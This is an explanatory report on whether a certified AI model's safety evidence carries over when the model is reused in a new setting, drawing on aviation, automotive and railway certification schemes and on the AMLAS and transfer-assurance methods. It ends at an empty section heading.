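# Reassessing a certified AI model's safety when it is reused in a different setting

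## What certification covers and what changes when a model is reused

The safety approval of an AI model is based on evidence about one use. When someone reuses the model in a setting with different operators, different people ready to catch its errors and different consequences when it fails, somebody has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. Engineers faced this question before machine learning, when they moved parts and programs from one product into another. It comes up more often now because copying a trained model costs almost nothing and a single model can go into many products.

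In a hypothetical case, a company trains a neural network to detect other aircraft in images from a forward-facing camera, and an aviation authority approves it for a crewed airliner. The network only sounds an alert and marks the other aircraft's position on a display. The pilot looks out, decides what to do and steers. A second company then installs the network in an uncrewed cargo aircraft without changing the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an image.

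Almost everything else is different. The network receives different inputs because the freighter flies mostly at night and carries its camera at another angle. The operator is now a supervisor on the ground who watches several aircraft over a data link, rather than a pilot in the seat. The pilot was also a backup who could notice an aircraft the network missed and avoid it in time, but the supervisor may have neither the view nor the time to do so. The network also has more control over the aircraft, since its output goes straight to the flight controls. Because nobody is aboard the freighter, an error now endangers only people in other aircraft and on the ground.

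These conditions together make up the model's *setting*. Retesting the network on its old images would give exactly the same score and provide no information about any of these conditions.

### What an approval claims

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that something meets specified requirements. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rule *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* requires each item of equipment on a large aeroplane to suit its intended function and to be installed within the limitations specified for it. EASA's neighbouring rule on system safety applies to equipment "as installed in the aeroplane". An approval therefore covers a product in a stated use, so the freighter company cannot rely on the airliner's approval alone.

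The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the same position. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes a system as "conventional" only if its function, technology and intended usage all closely match those of approved systems in common use. EASA's signs of novelty on a flight deck include any new use of an existing system that changes the crew's tasks or responsibilities. By either test, an existing network put to a different use counts as new.

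Two easily confused terms describe the stated use. The *intended purpose* is the use a provider states for a system, including its context and conditions. In this case, it is alerting an airliner's pilot to nearby traffic. European law attaches duties to some changes of purpose. The *operational design domain* is the stated range of operating conditions for which the maker designed the system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. If the network were reused on a freighter that flew only by day, on the airliner's routes and with the same camera mounting, it might stay within its operational design domain but fall outside its intended purpose.

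Evidence for the claim starts with a *hazard analysis*, the systematic search for ways a system could contribute to harm, with their causes and severity. Aviation engineers list the system's functions and ask what happens if each one fails or misbehaves. The list of failures can be short even when the technology is complicated. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, whose potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. A similar list for the aircraft-spotting network would contain missed aircraft, false alerts, wrong positions and an unnoticed shutdown of the network. Moving the network to the freighter adds no failures to the list, but it changes the consequences the analyst records for each one. A false alert that draws only a glance from the airliner's pilot may cause the freighter to turn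 unnecessarily towards other traffic.

A *safety case* sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to the National Academies, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim. A good safety case produces *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. In a 2026 paper, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system does its intended job safely and reliably inside its declared domain.

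The hard step is producing evidence about the network from a description of the setting. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on this. This matters for reuse because, if the first developer never recorded which facts about the airliner the training data and tests relied on, the freighter company has no list to check its own aircraft against.

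### Severity classes and design assurance levels

Aviation authorities classify failures by severity, then set how often each class of failure may happen. For large aeroplanes, the FAA and EASA use the same classes and frequency limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Target probability per flight hour | Usual design assurance level | Software objectives (with independence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | A | 71 (33) |
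| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 (21) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 (8) |
| Minor | Slight extra workload, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D | 26 (5) |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

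EASA explains how the strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, was derived. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. The rule-makers then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. Both authorities treat the figures as aids to engineering judgement, and neither requires a calculation where the failure is minor.

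Such targets work for parts that wear out or break, but work badly for design mistakes, which are in every copy from the first day. Nobody can test every state of a complex system to find these mistakes, so the authorities ask for rigour in development, in proportion to the severity of a failure. The *design assurance level* grades that rigour from A (strictest) to E. The International Federation of Airworthiness matches A to catastrophic failures and E to failures with no effect. The objectives in the last column come from DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, as counted in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*; "with independence" means that someone other than whoever did the work must check it. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a developer should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The severity class does not always determine the level by itself, since EASA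 lets designers take credit for independent functions or components when they assign levels.

Suppose the airliner's hazard analysis classed a missed aircraft as major because the pilot is also looking out. The FAA allows this reasoning, counting a crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as an "alleviating factor", though not as a replacement for sound design. It expects the applicant to verify that the crew will notice the failure and have time to act. The developer therefore builds the software to level C.

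Nobody on the freighter is looking out for traffic, which changes the risk calculation as well as the severity class. The same missed detection could end in a collision, which is catastrophic. The software therefore needs level A, which adds nine objectives and requires 33 independent checks instead of eight. Extra test flights would not satisfy these requirements, because they concern how the developer wrote, traced and verified the software's requirements and code. The FAA also generally does not accept a single failure that becomes catastrophic when combined with some operating condition, unless that condition is extremely remote. The company therefore could not rely on the network alone, however accurate it was, and the freighter would probably need a second, independent way of detecting traffic.

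The severity class, and therefore the required level, depends on the installation, the people around it, and who could get hurt. The existing guidance on who could get hurt fits uncrewed aircraft only loosely. The FAA asks applicants to consider people other than the occupants, but its examples are mechanics and ground handlers near the aeroplane.

Learned software is harder still to certify under this scheme, because DO-178C relies on tracing each line of code to a requirement, and nobody wrote a network's weights to meet one. A miss is also an unusual failure, because nothing has broken. The network has done what its training made it do, but that was not what its developers wanted. In 2021 Tambon and colleagues found that no certification method for machine-learning software existed. In August 2025 the committee behind SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a development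 standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning, was aiming to publish in June 2026. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation prepares the industry for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The alerting network fits Level 1, but a freighter that turns in response to the network's output, with no one working alongside it, seems to fit neither level.

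### Changing the setting and changing the model

The freighter company moved the model to a new setting without changing it. A developer can also change the model and keep the setting. If pilots report that the network misses gliders, for example, the developer may retrain it on pictures of gliders and send the new version to the same airliners. Both would change if the freighter company fine-tuned the network on images from its own camera before installing it.

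Retraining a model and moving it to a new setting affect different parts of the safety evidence, though both are often called "change". After retraining, the old test results come from a network that is no longer in use, but the hazard analysis, the pilot as backup and the severity classes stay the same. After a move, the test results still come from the network in use, but the hazard analysis, the backup and the severity classes may no longer hold. When the model and the setting both change, all of this evidence needs to be reassessed before it can be relied on.

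Healthcare lacks statistical tools for retraining models on incoming patient data without loosening the standards of evaluation, according to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation. Even with such tools, a hospital would not know whether its model was safe in another hospital.

It might seem that an unchanged network at least keeps its error rate. It need not. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to buy a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases and worse on rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network misses 1 per cent of aircraft by day and 20 per cent at night. If 95 per cent of the airliner's encounters happen by day, the overall miss rate is

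0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

If half of the freighter's encounters happen at night, the rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The network misses more than five times as many aircraft because the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs, has changed. Its weights and its ability in each condition are the same. In this example, an engineer who knew both profiles could have predicted the new rate from the old tests, but not from the headline figure of 1.95 per cent alone.

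Reassessment on reuse concerns an unchanged model in a new setting. This report includes cases where both the model and the setting have changed only when the sources do not separate the two kinds of change. This can happen with language models, because developers may release a new version while customers are connecting the model to new tools.

### Models that hold no certificate

An authority can test whether the aircraft-spotting network performs its one function, but a *general-purpose model*, which can do many distinct tasks and go into many products, has no single function to test. Most such models are not certified. Alur and colleagues write that today's complex AI models come without safety guarantees for their predictions, and they list how to certify AI systems among the open research problems.

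For these models, "certified" is shorthand for a finding, by the developer or an outside evaluator, that release is acceptable. The term overstates that finding, because an aviation authority sets its requirements beforehand and approves a stated use, while a decision to release a general-purpose model has to cover uses that nobody has described yet.

Still, the question about reuse is the same. If a chat model suggests the wrong command for deleting files, the person reading it may notice the mistake. In *agentic use*, where the model acts through tools over several steps, it can run the command itself. The workshop's participants agreed that how much harm an action does depends on where it happens. Their example was a robot spilling water, which may be annoying in a laboratory but disastrous in the home of someone who needs assistance.

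People who agree on this still hold four main views about what should follow. The first is that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, so every new setting needs its own safety argument. The second, common among engineers who build products from ready-made components, is that evidence about a component remains valid wherever the new user can show that its stated conditions hold. The third is that a record of safe use can count towards the next use once someone has adjusted it for the differences. The fourth, which applies only to general-purpose models, is that the developer can assess the model once on behalf of everyone who builds on it.

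## The view that safety must be argued afresh for every setting

Some engineers hold that nobody can say whether the aircraft-spotting network is safe without knowing the system and setting it is used in. On this view, showing that a part is safe in one setting doesn't show that it is safe in another, so the freighter company has to make its own safety case from the beginning.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

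The best-known engineering version of this view comes from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) compared five accidents of the late 1990s and found that in most of them the components had met their specifications.

The Mars Polar Lander shows how this can happen. Nobody knows for certain why it was lost, but investigators identified a most likely cause. A sensor on each of its three legs signalled contact with the ground, and these sensors normally give a brief false signal when the legs unfold. Engineers knew about the false signal, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the programmers did not write code to ignore it. When the software began using the sensor data, 40 metres above the surface, it treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at 22 metres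 per second. No component had broken, so a spare sensor or a second copy of the program would not have helped.

Leveson therefore separates reliability, which means doing what the specification requires, from safety, which concerns harm. Applied to reuse, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reliable component does what its specification requires.
2. Whether that behaviour is safe depends on its effects in the system around it.
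3. The designers chose the specification for one system and one environment.
4. Therefore, reliable service in the old system does not establish safety in a new one.

Some data support the second premise. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from written requirements that did not match what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

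Leveson adds that success makes organizations complacent. After 30 years of good navigation at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, people there widely thought that "orbiting Mars is routine", and they paid too little attention to navigation risks before losing the Mars Climate Orbiter. The office in charge of the Titan rocket considered its software mature and had halved its support for monitoring software work since 1994. An engineer then entered a wrong constant, nobody caught it, and a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit. After a good record, an organization can thus cut the people who would have noticed the next mistake. The freighter company's managers could be similarly tempted to treat the airliner's approval as a reason to pay for less testing.

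Leveson goes further and writes that safe use elsewhere provides "no information" about safety in the current system. That is too strong, because years of service are useful evidence that a program runs without crashing on ordinary inputs, even if this settles nothing about harm. The five cases were all accidents, so they can show how reuse goes wrong but not how often. Leveson's recommendation is milder and allows engineers to reuse software if they analyse its safety in the new system and do not rely on testing alone.

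A regulator can also permit uses that a certification does not cover. MIT PSAS, the research group that develops Leveson's methods, lists a 2025 case study of the Sikorsky S-92A helicopter. The helicopter's certification does not cover landing on raised offshore platforms, but it is used mainly in the offshore industry, under exemptions from the FAA. The case study uses a hypothetical accident, modelled on a real incident, to trace unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the regulator.

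### The portability trap

Computer scientists learn to value code that works anywhere. The same classification method can predict which defendants will reoffend, which borrowers will default and which applicants will make bad employees. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) warn of a "portability trap", in which a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another.

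Their main example is a risk score that helps a judge decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. A developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the score produces no racial disparity above some limit. But the judge makes the decision, and judges respond to scores differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool recommends detention for 30 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. In a court where the judge always follows it, the two rates are equal. In another court, the judge accepts every recommendation to detain but also detains some people the tool would release: 10 per cent of them in one group and 30 per cent in the other. The detention rates become

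30% + 0.10 × 70% = 37% and 30% + 0.30 × 70% = 51%.

The tool is the same in both courts, but in the second there is a gap of 14 percentage points.

The argument starts from the premise that fairness is a property of the whole decision process, including its people and institutions. A designer can therefore promise fairness only by building in assumptions about them, and those assumptions hold in some places but not others. The close fit that makes a system fair in one court also makes it hard to move to another. Selbst and colleagues also doubt that statistical methods for adapting a model to new data can solve this, because those methods represent a new context only as a change in the distribution of inputs and labels, which does not include a judge's habits.

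The argument applies fairly well to the freighter, with the pilot in place of the judge. It is weaker in one respect, because a mid-air collision counts as harm everywhere, so an engineer moving the network at least knows what to prevent. Between courts, even the goal can change, because communities disagree about what fairness requires.

### What the model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion about language models by considering what information a model has. Their central example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model writing the email has no access to that page. To stop the model from ever helping with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

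Their argument can be set out in the same way:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts about its use.
2. The model often lacks those facts, and a malicious user can withhold them.
3. A model cannot reliably act on facts it does not have.
4. Therefore, no training of the model alone can make its uses safe, and the main defences have to sit elsewhere, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

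Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse, and they think it applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The second premise has weakened in some settings, because a model that can browse may open the link and read the page. But whoever builds the product decides whether the model can browse, so this too depends on the setting. The premise holds completely for the aircraft-spotting network, because nothing in a camera image shows whether a pilot is also looking out.

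A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. That is a fair point about where to put protections, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that training models to refuse is not useless. But it does not address reuse, because a developer can sensibly build a protection into a model without knowing whether it will be sufficient in someone else's product.

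One experiment shows how much a safety rating can depend on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model rated each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific person whose profile a professional in the field had written. The same answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people. They scored 5 to 6 for people with few vulnerabilities, so the generic rating was slightly cautious for that group.

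Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five personal facts to the questions, either the ones professionals thought most relevant or the ones users said they would most likely reveal. Neither set closed the gap. The study was exploratory and no human experts checked the ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Prompts, tools and workflow

In the arguments so far, the component behaves the same way in both settings and only the consequences change. A language model's behaviour changes too, because a company that builds a new product around the model rewrites most of its input. That input includes the developer's instructions, any documents the software retrieves, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps.

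*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can assess a model's safety properties separately from its prompts, retrieval, tools and users' workflows. If so, testing the model alone gives evidence about a configuration that the new product may never use, and a model that learned to refuse a request in chat may not refuse it when acting through tools. The paper also points out that a supplier may update a model without the product's owner having any say, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification.

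They offer this as a premise, drawn from a review of 112 studies, and do not measure how much a model's behaviour changes with its setting. If it changed only a little, old tests would still be a useful guide. Their remedy, reusable templates for safety cases, is less drastic than the premise might suggest. A developer keeps the form of the argument but states the context, the limits of control and the assumed capabilities each time. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would go further and issue a separate, revocable certificate for each deployment.

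### Commercial models in military use

The view matters most when armed forces adopt models that companies developed for the general public. Suppose a company has tested a model that summarises documents for office workers. If the model confuses two addresses in an email thread, someone wastes an afternoon. If an intelligence unit uses it to summarise reports about possible targets, the same error could put an apartment building on a list of targets. The office tests did not measure the effects of such an error, or account for analysts who may have only minutes to check a summary or no access to the original reports, or for enemies who may plant false documents for the model to read.

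Military use of AI models has grown quickly. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agentic uses. In February 2026 the department broke with Anthropic, which had refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that the best current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. This argument is an example of the systems view, because the company was judging one use of its models and was willing to sell the same models for other military work.

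Some safety researchers argue more broadly that, for general-purpose models in military use, developers rather than an authority now decide how much risk is acceptable. They also say developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own and used talk of an arms race to justify lower thresholds. This complaint is strongest where a developer's general release tests are the only safety evidence. It is harder to apply to a particular deployment, because a contract does not show whether the armed forces did their own hazard analysis, and they may not publish one.

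Leveson saw a similar difficulty in commercial software two decades earlier. Suppliers add features so that they can sell one product to many customers, and every feature makes the safety analysis harder. A general-purpose model is an extreme case. Still, when a purchased system has problems, reuse may not be the cause. MIT PSAS lists a 2025 report on the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which adopted a commercial health-record system and found defects in 39 per cent of its clinical data dictionary. Usability flaws contributed to patient deaths. But the department had also left clinicians out of the purchase and never set clear requirements, and those mistakes could also have ruined a custom-built system.

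### Reusing the evidence but not the conclusion

One objection to this view is that thousands of products run on the same few operating systems and mathematical libraries. If no evidence carried over, every manufacturer would have to verify all of that code again for each product, which hardly any could afford. It is also hard to believe that existing evidence about a sorting routine becomes worthless each time the routine is used in a new product.

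*Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) avoids part of the objection by limiting its proposals to application software. This restriction makes sense because an operating system shares out memory and processor time in much the same way everywhere, while application software contains decisions about how one particular machine should behave. General-purpose models fit neither category neatly. Companies build on them as they would on an operating system, but, like application software, the models also produce the behaviour that can cause harm.

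Their main reply is that engineers may reuse evidence but must reach the safety conclusion again. They want the original developer to record why the design is as it is, what it assumes about its environment, how each requirement leads to the code, and what the first hazard analysis found. The new user would then compare these records with the new system and analyse the hazards again.

United Space Alliance, a space contractor, lacked such records when it adapted aircraft satellite-navigation units for spacecraft. The documents gave the equations but seldom the reasons for them. The company expected proven units to need little testing, but the work took far more time and money than planned. Some design faults that had never appeared on flights lasting minutes or hours emerged on much longer space missions.

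Good records can make reuse quick. Weiss spent about six weeks writing reusable specifications for a family of small experimental satellites, then used them to assemble a two-satellite version with a new control program in under an hour. The test was modest because it ended in simulation and the satellites had not yet flown.

The reply resolves much of the dispute. The freighter company can keep the network's test results and its list of failures, but has to redo the judgements that depended on the airliner. Few engineers who reuse components would object to that, but they would disagree about when the analysis can stop. Leveson doubts that anyone can foresee all the interactions in a complex system, so on this view a component that meets every recorded condition may still be unsafe in its new setting.

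Learned models make the reply harder to use. Leveson and Weiss want engineers to go back to the specification, which records the reasons for the design, but a network's weights have no such specification. The freighter company cannot look up why the network overlooks a certain shape of aircraft. It can only test, and Leveson does not accept testing alone. When analysis is too expensive or beyond current methods, Leveson advises engineers to consider rebuilding the software. The freighter company could perhaps train its own detector, but a hospital that builds on a large language model could not train a replacement. It would have to restrict what the model can do until the remaining hazards are few enough to analyse.

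## The view that evidence about a component carries over under stated conditions

Many engineers who build products from ready-made parts think that the new analysis Leveson asks for can often be short. They argue that if a supplier has shown that its software meets its specification, the next company should be able to rely on that result after checking a list of conditions. Each condition is an *assumption of use*, something that must hold in the new setting for the earlier evidence to count.

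Evidence about a component carries over only if the supplier can write down every condition that matters and the new user can check each one. Aviation, the car industry and the railways have all developed procedures for doing so.

### How a software component earns credit in aviation

The US aviation procedure comes from the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular the FAA still lists as active. It is guidance rather than law, and companies may propose another method. The FAA's examples of reusable components are software libraries, operating systems and communication protocols. Before 2004, a supplier could either resubmit its documents and repeat the work for each new system, or trace the documents back to an earlier approval and justify reusing them. No procedure existed for passing accepted evidence from one company to another.

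Under the circular, a *developer* makes the component, an *integrator* builds it into an aircraft system, and an *applicant* asks the FAA to approve the product. One company may fill more than one role. The developer starts with a plan that identifies the component as reusable and describes its intended use, limits, possible failures and software level (the grade from A to E). All the companies and the FAA have to agree to this at the start, partly because the first applicant will probably spend more than it would on ordinary software.

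The plan includes a table, or an equivalent, covering every applicable objective in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. For each objective, the developer states the credit it wants, its assumptions, its evidence and the work left for the integrator. Full credit means the developer's evidence meets the objective and the integrator has nothing more to do. With partial credit the integrator must finish the work, and with no credit the integrator must do all of it.

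The FAA does not let a developer claim full credit for an objective that needs any further work, even if the developer has described that work in complete detail. Credit also depends on the developer's assumptions, such as the assumption that the integrator will use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor) with the same settings. An integrator that switches compilers loses any credit that depended on that assumption.

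The developer then hands over the evidence, the test procedures and a list of known faults. A short data sheet summarises the component's functions, limits, assumptions, configuration and open problem reports. Suppliers often want to keep their source code secret, so they may hold some material in escrow as long as the FAA can inspect it. The developer must also keep a list of everyone who uses the component and agree with them on how to share reports of problems in service.

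The integrator has to confirm that each assumption holds in its own system and complete every objective that earned partial or no credit. It measures timing and memory use on its own computer. It also works out how serious each known fault would be in this aircraft, which the developer usually cannot know.

### Why acceptance follows a real product

If all this goes well, the FAA sends the developer an acceptance letter, but only after it has approved a product or piece of equipment that contains the component. When the equipment depends heavily on the aircraft around it, the FAA typically waits until it has approved the installation as well because, according to the circular, those dependencies are complicated and specific to the aircraft.

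A similar reason probably applies to simpler components. Much of the table describes work that someone else will do later. Until an integrator has tried that work, nobody knows whether the instructions are complete or the assumptions make sense to an outsider. The letter also summarises the technical problems from the first project and the extra tests the integrator ran, so the next user can learn from them.

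After that, a company can reuse the component without another FAA review of the component's data if the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the limits in the letter, and no concern arises about installation, safety, operation, function or performance. But the FAA still examines the new project. Its staff read the letter, check that the new applicant has met the assumptions, and look at how the component has performed in service. They may also call the office that issued the letter.

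The acceptance letter must state that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The FAA may re-examine the component's data if it has a concern about the new installation. The letter does not cover a modified component until the FAA accepts it again as part of a project. If the FAA orders a safety fix to any system that contains the component, the component may no longer be reusable in any project.

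The circular also lists changes that could make a modified component unsafe, including a higher software level, new flight crew procedures and a heavier pilot workload. Moving an unmodified component to another aircraft can produce all of these. Because the freighter company does not modify the network, it would not trigger the FAA's analysis of changes to a component and would have to find the same differences through its own safety assessment.

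### Work that a supplier cannot finish

Most of the common reuse problems that the FAA describes arise because the developer does not know the final system. A developer can trace its code to its own requirements but most likely cannot trace those requirements to the needs of the aircraft. It also cannot confirm that its design decisions leave the aircraft safe. The FAA therefore expects the integrator to do more work.

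How much testing to repeat depends on whether the new system has a different processor, compiler or memory. The circular lists questions to consider but gives no formula. It also lists tests that a developer typically cannot complete, such as tests of the software running on the final hardware, flight tests, and test pilots' and human-factors specialists' evaluations of how the component affects the flight deck. The integrator is therefore responsible from the start for evidence about the people who use a component.

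A reused component often contains functions that the new product does not need, and the integrator has to make sure that nothing can switch them on by accident. The component may also receive values that never occurred in its first system, so both companies have to test how it handles out-of-range inputs. Overlooking an assumption made for the first system can be disastrous even with conventional software, as the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket showed.

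In practice, the procedure comes close to Leveson and Weiss's advice to reuse the evidence but reach the safety conclusion again.

### Cars and railways

Car makers buy chips and software from suppliers who often do not know which vehicle their product will go into. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets these suppliers develop a product as a *safety element out of context*. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about the safety goals, system design and operating conditions that a car maker would normally provide, then derives its safety requirements from those assumptions.

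Some assumptions concern timing or the required grade of rigour, and others concern protection elsewhere in the car. The chip maker Renesas, for example, describes a component that relies on the surrounding system to check messages for corruption. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that the integrator must verify and fulfil every assumption of use. If some assumptions do not fit the new vehicle, Renesas analyses the effects.

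The main difference from aviation is that a car supplier can complete its evidence before any vehicle uses the part, while an aviation supplier gets its letter only after somebody has installed the component in an approved product. The car industry's method is quicker, but the supplier's assumptions may be guesses that no integrator has yet tried to meet.

European railways divide the evidence by how general it is. EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, distinguishes three kinds of safety case:

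- A *generic product* case covers a device that could go into many kinds of system, such as a unit that operates signals.
- A *generic application* case covers a class of systems, such as interlockings, which prevent trains from taking conflicting routes, for stations of a similar type.
- A *specific application* case covers one installation, such as the interlocking at a particular station, including its track layout and how engineers installed it.

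Railways in different countries can share approvals through *cross-acceptance*. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) defines this as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. But BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition of the current standard, limits the aim of cross-acceptance to generic products and generic applications, and excludes specific applications. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, takes the same position. A project may use generic safety cases as support, but only a safety case for the specific application can be the basis for acceptance.

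The generic evidence comes with conditions. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch edition of the previous version, requires suppliers to state their assumptions about the setting as "safety-related application conditions". Each condition must correspond to at least one hazard, name who has to act on it, and make sense without other documents. A company that builds the product into a larger system must either show that it has met each condition or pass it on to the next user, so that any condition not yet met reaches the people who run or maintain the railway.

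This tracks assumptions more strictly than a general warning in a manual does, but long lists of conditions take effort to check. NEN notes that more generic systems usually need more conditions, because the supplier knows less about how people will use the system. It also warns of conditions that are ambiguous, impossible to apply or wrongly marked as met. Like the FAA, the railway scheme ties generic approval to a real case, since a generic application is accepted together with the first specific application that uses it.

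### When the training data carry the requirements

All three schemes assume that a supplier can say what its component should do. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learned model's safety can depend instead on the examples developers choose for training. If those examples come mostly from daylight flights, daylight is in effect part of the specification, even if nobody wrote it down.

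Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, try to make such hidden requirements explicit. Their AMLAS method, from the University of York, produces a safety case for a learned component in six stages. Developers set the scope, derive safety requirements for the model, justify the data, train the model, test it on separate data, and check it again after installation. At each stage they fill in a template that links a claim to its evidence and to the context in which the claim holds.

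Like Leveson, the York group ties every safety claim to a stated system and environment. Its worked example is a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The network must detect a sign in 95 per cent of video frames when the car is within 80 metres of it, and must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must stay below 1 per cent per frame.

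The distance depends on how fast the vehicle can travel and how well it brakes, so it would change if someone put the network in another vehicle. Suppose, with invented braking figures, that a car travels at 20 metres per second and slows comfortably by 2.5 metres per second every second. Ignoring any delay before braking, it needs

20² / (2 × 2.5) = 80 metres.

A loaded lorry travelling at the same speed, but slowing by only 2 metres per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop. If it starts braking 80 metres away, it passes the sign at about 32 kilometres per hour. This happens even though the network has met its original requirement, because that requirement was set for a car.

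The developers next translate these requirements into ones they can test on a model. In the example, they require an average detection score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. They then require the data to be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between kinds of sign. The example uses photographs from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so the developers must remove images of signs that do not appear on British roads. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers often reuse data sets, but they require an argument that the data suit the new context.

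The last stage produces a deployment assumptions log, which is similar to an aviation data sheet. In it, developers list the hardware, sensors and supporting software, along with the inputs they expect the model to receive. If they compress the network to fit a smaller computer, they must repeat the tests on that computer. They also need monitors to detect when the system has left its tested conditions, and a way to revisit the hazard analysis. When one team applied AMLAS to a prostate cancer system, clinical use revealed a hazard that the design team had not identified. The model could find cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

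The main benefit of AMLAS for someone reusing a model is the records it produces. The freighter company could read which images, cameras and weather conditions the airliner's tests covered. These records may not be enough, however. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to set precise safety measures for a model, how to justify the data from a safety perspective, and how to keep the evidence valid over time. They also designed AMLAS for conventional networks such as image classifiers, not for large language models.

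### Transfer assurance is about retraining

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, the York researchers Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) use the term "transfer assurance" for a related idea. It applies to a model that developers retrain after deployment, rather than one they move to a new setting. Small changes in training data can alter a network unpredictably, so under current practice developers would have to repeat the whole safety assessment after every update. Picardi and colleagues want to repeat only the parts that the update affects. They were inspired by transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a network fixed and retrain the rest.

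The proposed process begins with the safety case for the original model. Developers review its assumptions and build monitors for conditions that would undermine the argument if they changed. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices would need a monitor for other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess the effect on the safety case and decide whether to retrain the model, restrict its use or revise the argument. If they retrain the model, they reassess the affected parts and update the monitors.

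Although the proposal is not about new settings, the monitors could help with reuse. In one example, a classifier is right 87 per cent of the time and meets the relevant kind of object once every 10 hours. If each encounter involves a single classification, the expected rate of errors is

0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 per hour,

or about one error every 77 hours. If the classifier moved to a setting with one encounter per hour, errors would come ten times as often with no change in its accuracy. A monitor that counts encounters could detect this, and retraining on the same kind of images might not be the right response. The operators may do better to limit where the system runs.

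However, monitors cover only what their designers chose to measure. A monitor that checks camera images, for example, would not detect that there is no longer a pilot. Picardi and colleagues also acknowledge that shifts in complex inputs such as images are hard to detect, and they had no strategy yet for assuring only part of an incrementally retrained model. Their proposal is therefore more a research plan than a ready method, even for the problem it addresses.

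### A credit table for the aircraft-spotting network

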